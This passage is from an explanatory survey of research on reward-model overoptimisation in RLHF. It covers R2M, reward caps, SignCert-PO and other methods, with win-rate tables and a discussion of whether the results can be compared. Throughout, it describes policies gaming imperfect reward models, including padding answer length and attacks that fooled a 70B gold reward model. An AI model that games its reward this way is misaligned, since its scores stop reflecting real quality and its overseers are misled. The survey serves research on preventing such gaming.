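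R2M also has a loss term intended to widen the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt, since training stalls when those scores are too close. But the loss first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so widening every gap by the same factor doesn't change the term. It mainly favours scores in which one answer stands out from the rest, whether or not that answer is better.

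### Limiting the score

The methods so far try to correct the score, but designers can also limit the harm a wrong score does, most simply by capping it. In the invented example, a cap of 4 points would remove any reason to write more than 200 words, and a cap of 10 would let answers grow to 500. A cap of 2 would be too strict. About three-quarters of the starting policy's answers are longer than 100 words, so they would all get the same score and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from.

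Chen and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. A well-chosen cap improved PPO's results for answers of about the original length, but an aggressive one hindered learning. The right cap also depends on other settings. Without a cap, reducing PPO's limit on each update improved results by around 2.5 points on their scale, but adding a cap made the best limit harder to identify. The right cap is therefore hard to choose without a separate measure of quality.

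### Discounting fragile updates

An error in the score does the most direct damage when it reverses the sign of an answer's advantage, because this also reverses the update. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the reward head would have to change to move an answer's score to the other side of the average for its prompt.

Let h be an answer's internal features, h̄ the average features of all the answers to the same prompt, and w the reward head's weights. The answer's advantage is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing the weights by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that can reverse its sign has length

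Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but the first answer's features are at a distance of 2 from the average and the second's are at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training then makes the first answer more likely, but more slowly, and makes the second less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. SignCert-PO sets ε so that a fixed share of each batch, 40% in one experiment, gets a negative multiplier.

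The table shows how often a gold model preferred the final policy's answers to human-written ones. AdvPO is an earlier method that estimates a reward model's uncertainty from its internal features and optimises a pessimistic score.

| Model and task | Ensemble with variance penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
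| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO also beat the behaviour-supported method everywhere except on the Qwen 1.5B summaries, where the behaviour-supported method reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO added almost no training time. With the smallest model, its final gold score was higher than the peak of an ordinary run, so early stopping alone could not have matched it.

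The advantage was largest when the reward model had little preference data and shrank as the data grew. The method also needs a KL penalty, because the gold score still collapsed when the penalty's weight was only 0.001. It targets only sign errors, but a very large error on one answer can shift the average and reverse the updates for the others. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by win rate according to the gold model, which designers wouldn't have in a real project.

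### Can the results be compared?

These works use different measures of quality and different rivals, so their numbers can't be ranked against each other:

| Work | Measure of quality | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Reward model with 7 billion parameters | Ways of combining data, reward models and policies |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Reward model with 70 billion parameters, and language-model judges | Ensembles, and training on answers to unrelated prompts |
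| Chen and colleagues | Mainly a language-model judge, at equal length | Length penalties, caps and DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and win rates on summaries | Frozen and retrained reward models |
| Ono and colleagues | Reward model with 8 billion parameters, or GPT-4.1 Nano | Ensembles, AdvPO and the behaviour-supported method |

The gold models can be exploited too. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the ground truth in their controlled experiment, but their attacks fooled the same model 83% of the time.

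The same method can also give very different results in different papers. Coste and colleagues found that penalising disagreement in an ensemble greatly reduced overoptimisation. When Ono and colleagues tested it, Pythia 1B's win rate fell from 15.7% before training to 6.1% after. They used three reward models instead of five, and made each one smaller so that the ensemble's total size matched that of a single model. Matching total size is a fair way to control for compute, but it handicaps the ensemble if small reward models are much easier to exploit.

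All the favourable results for adversarial training, the two-output reward model, edited reward heads, R2M and SignCert-PO come from the teams that proposed them. The comparison by Wolf and colleagues is the closest to neutral because they were not promoting a new method, although one of them, Kirk, also co-wrote the ensemble paper by Coste and colleagues. With small reward models, they found that averaging the scores or weights of the reward models from successive rounds worked about as well as using only the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the results of training on all the data.
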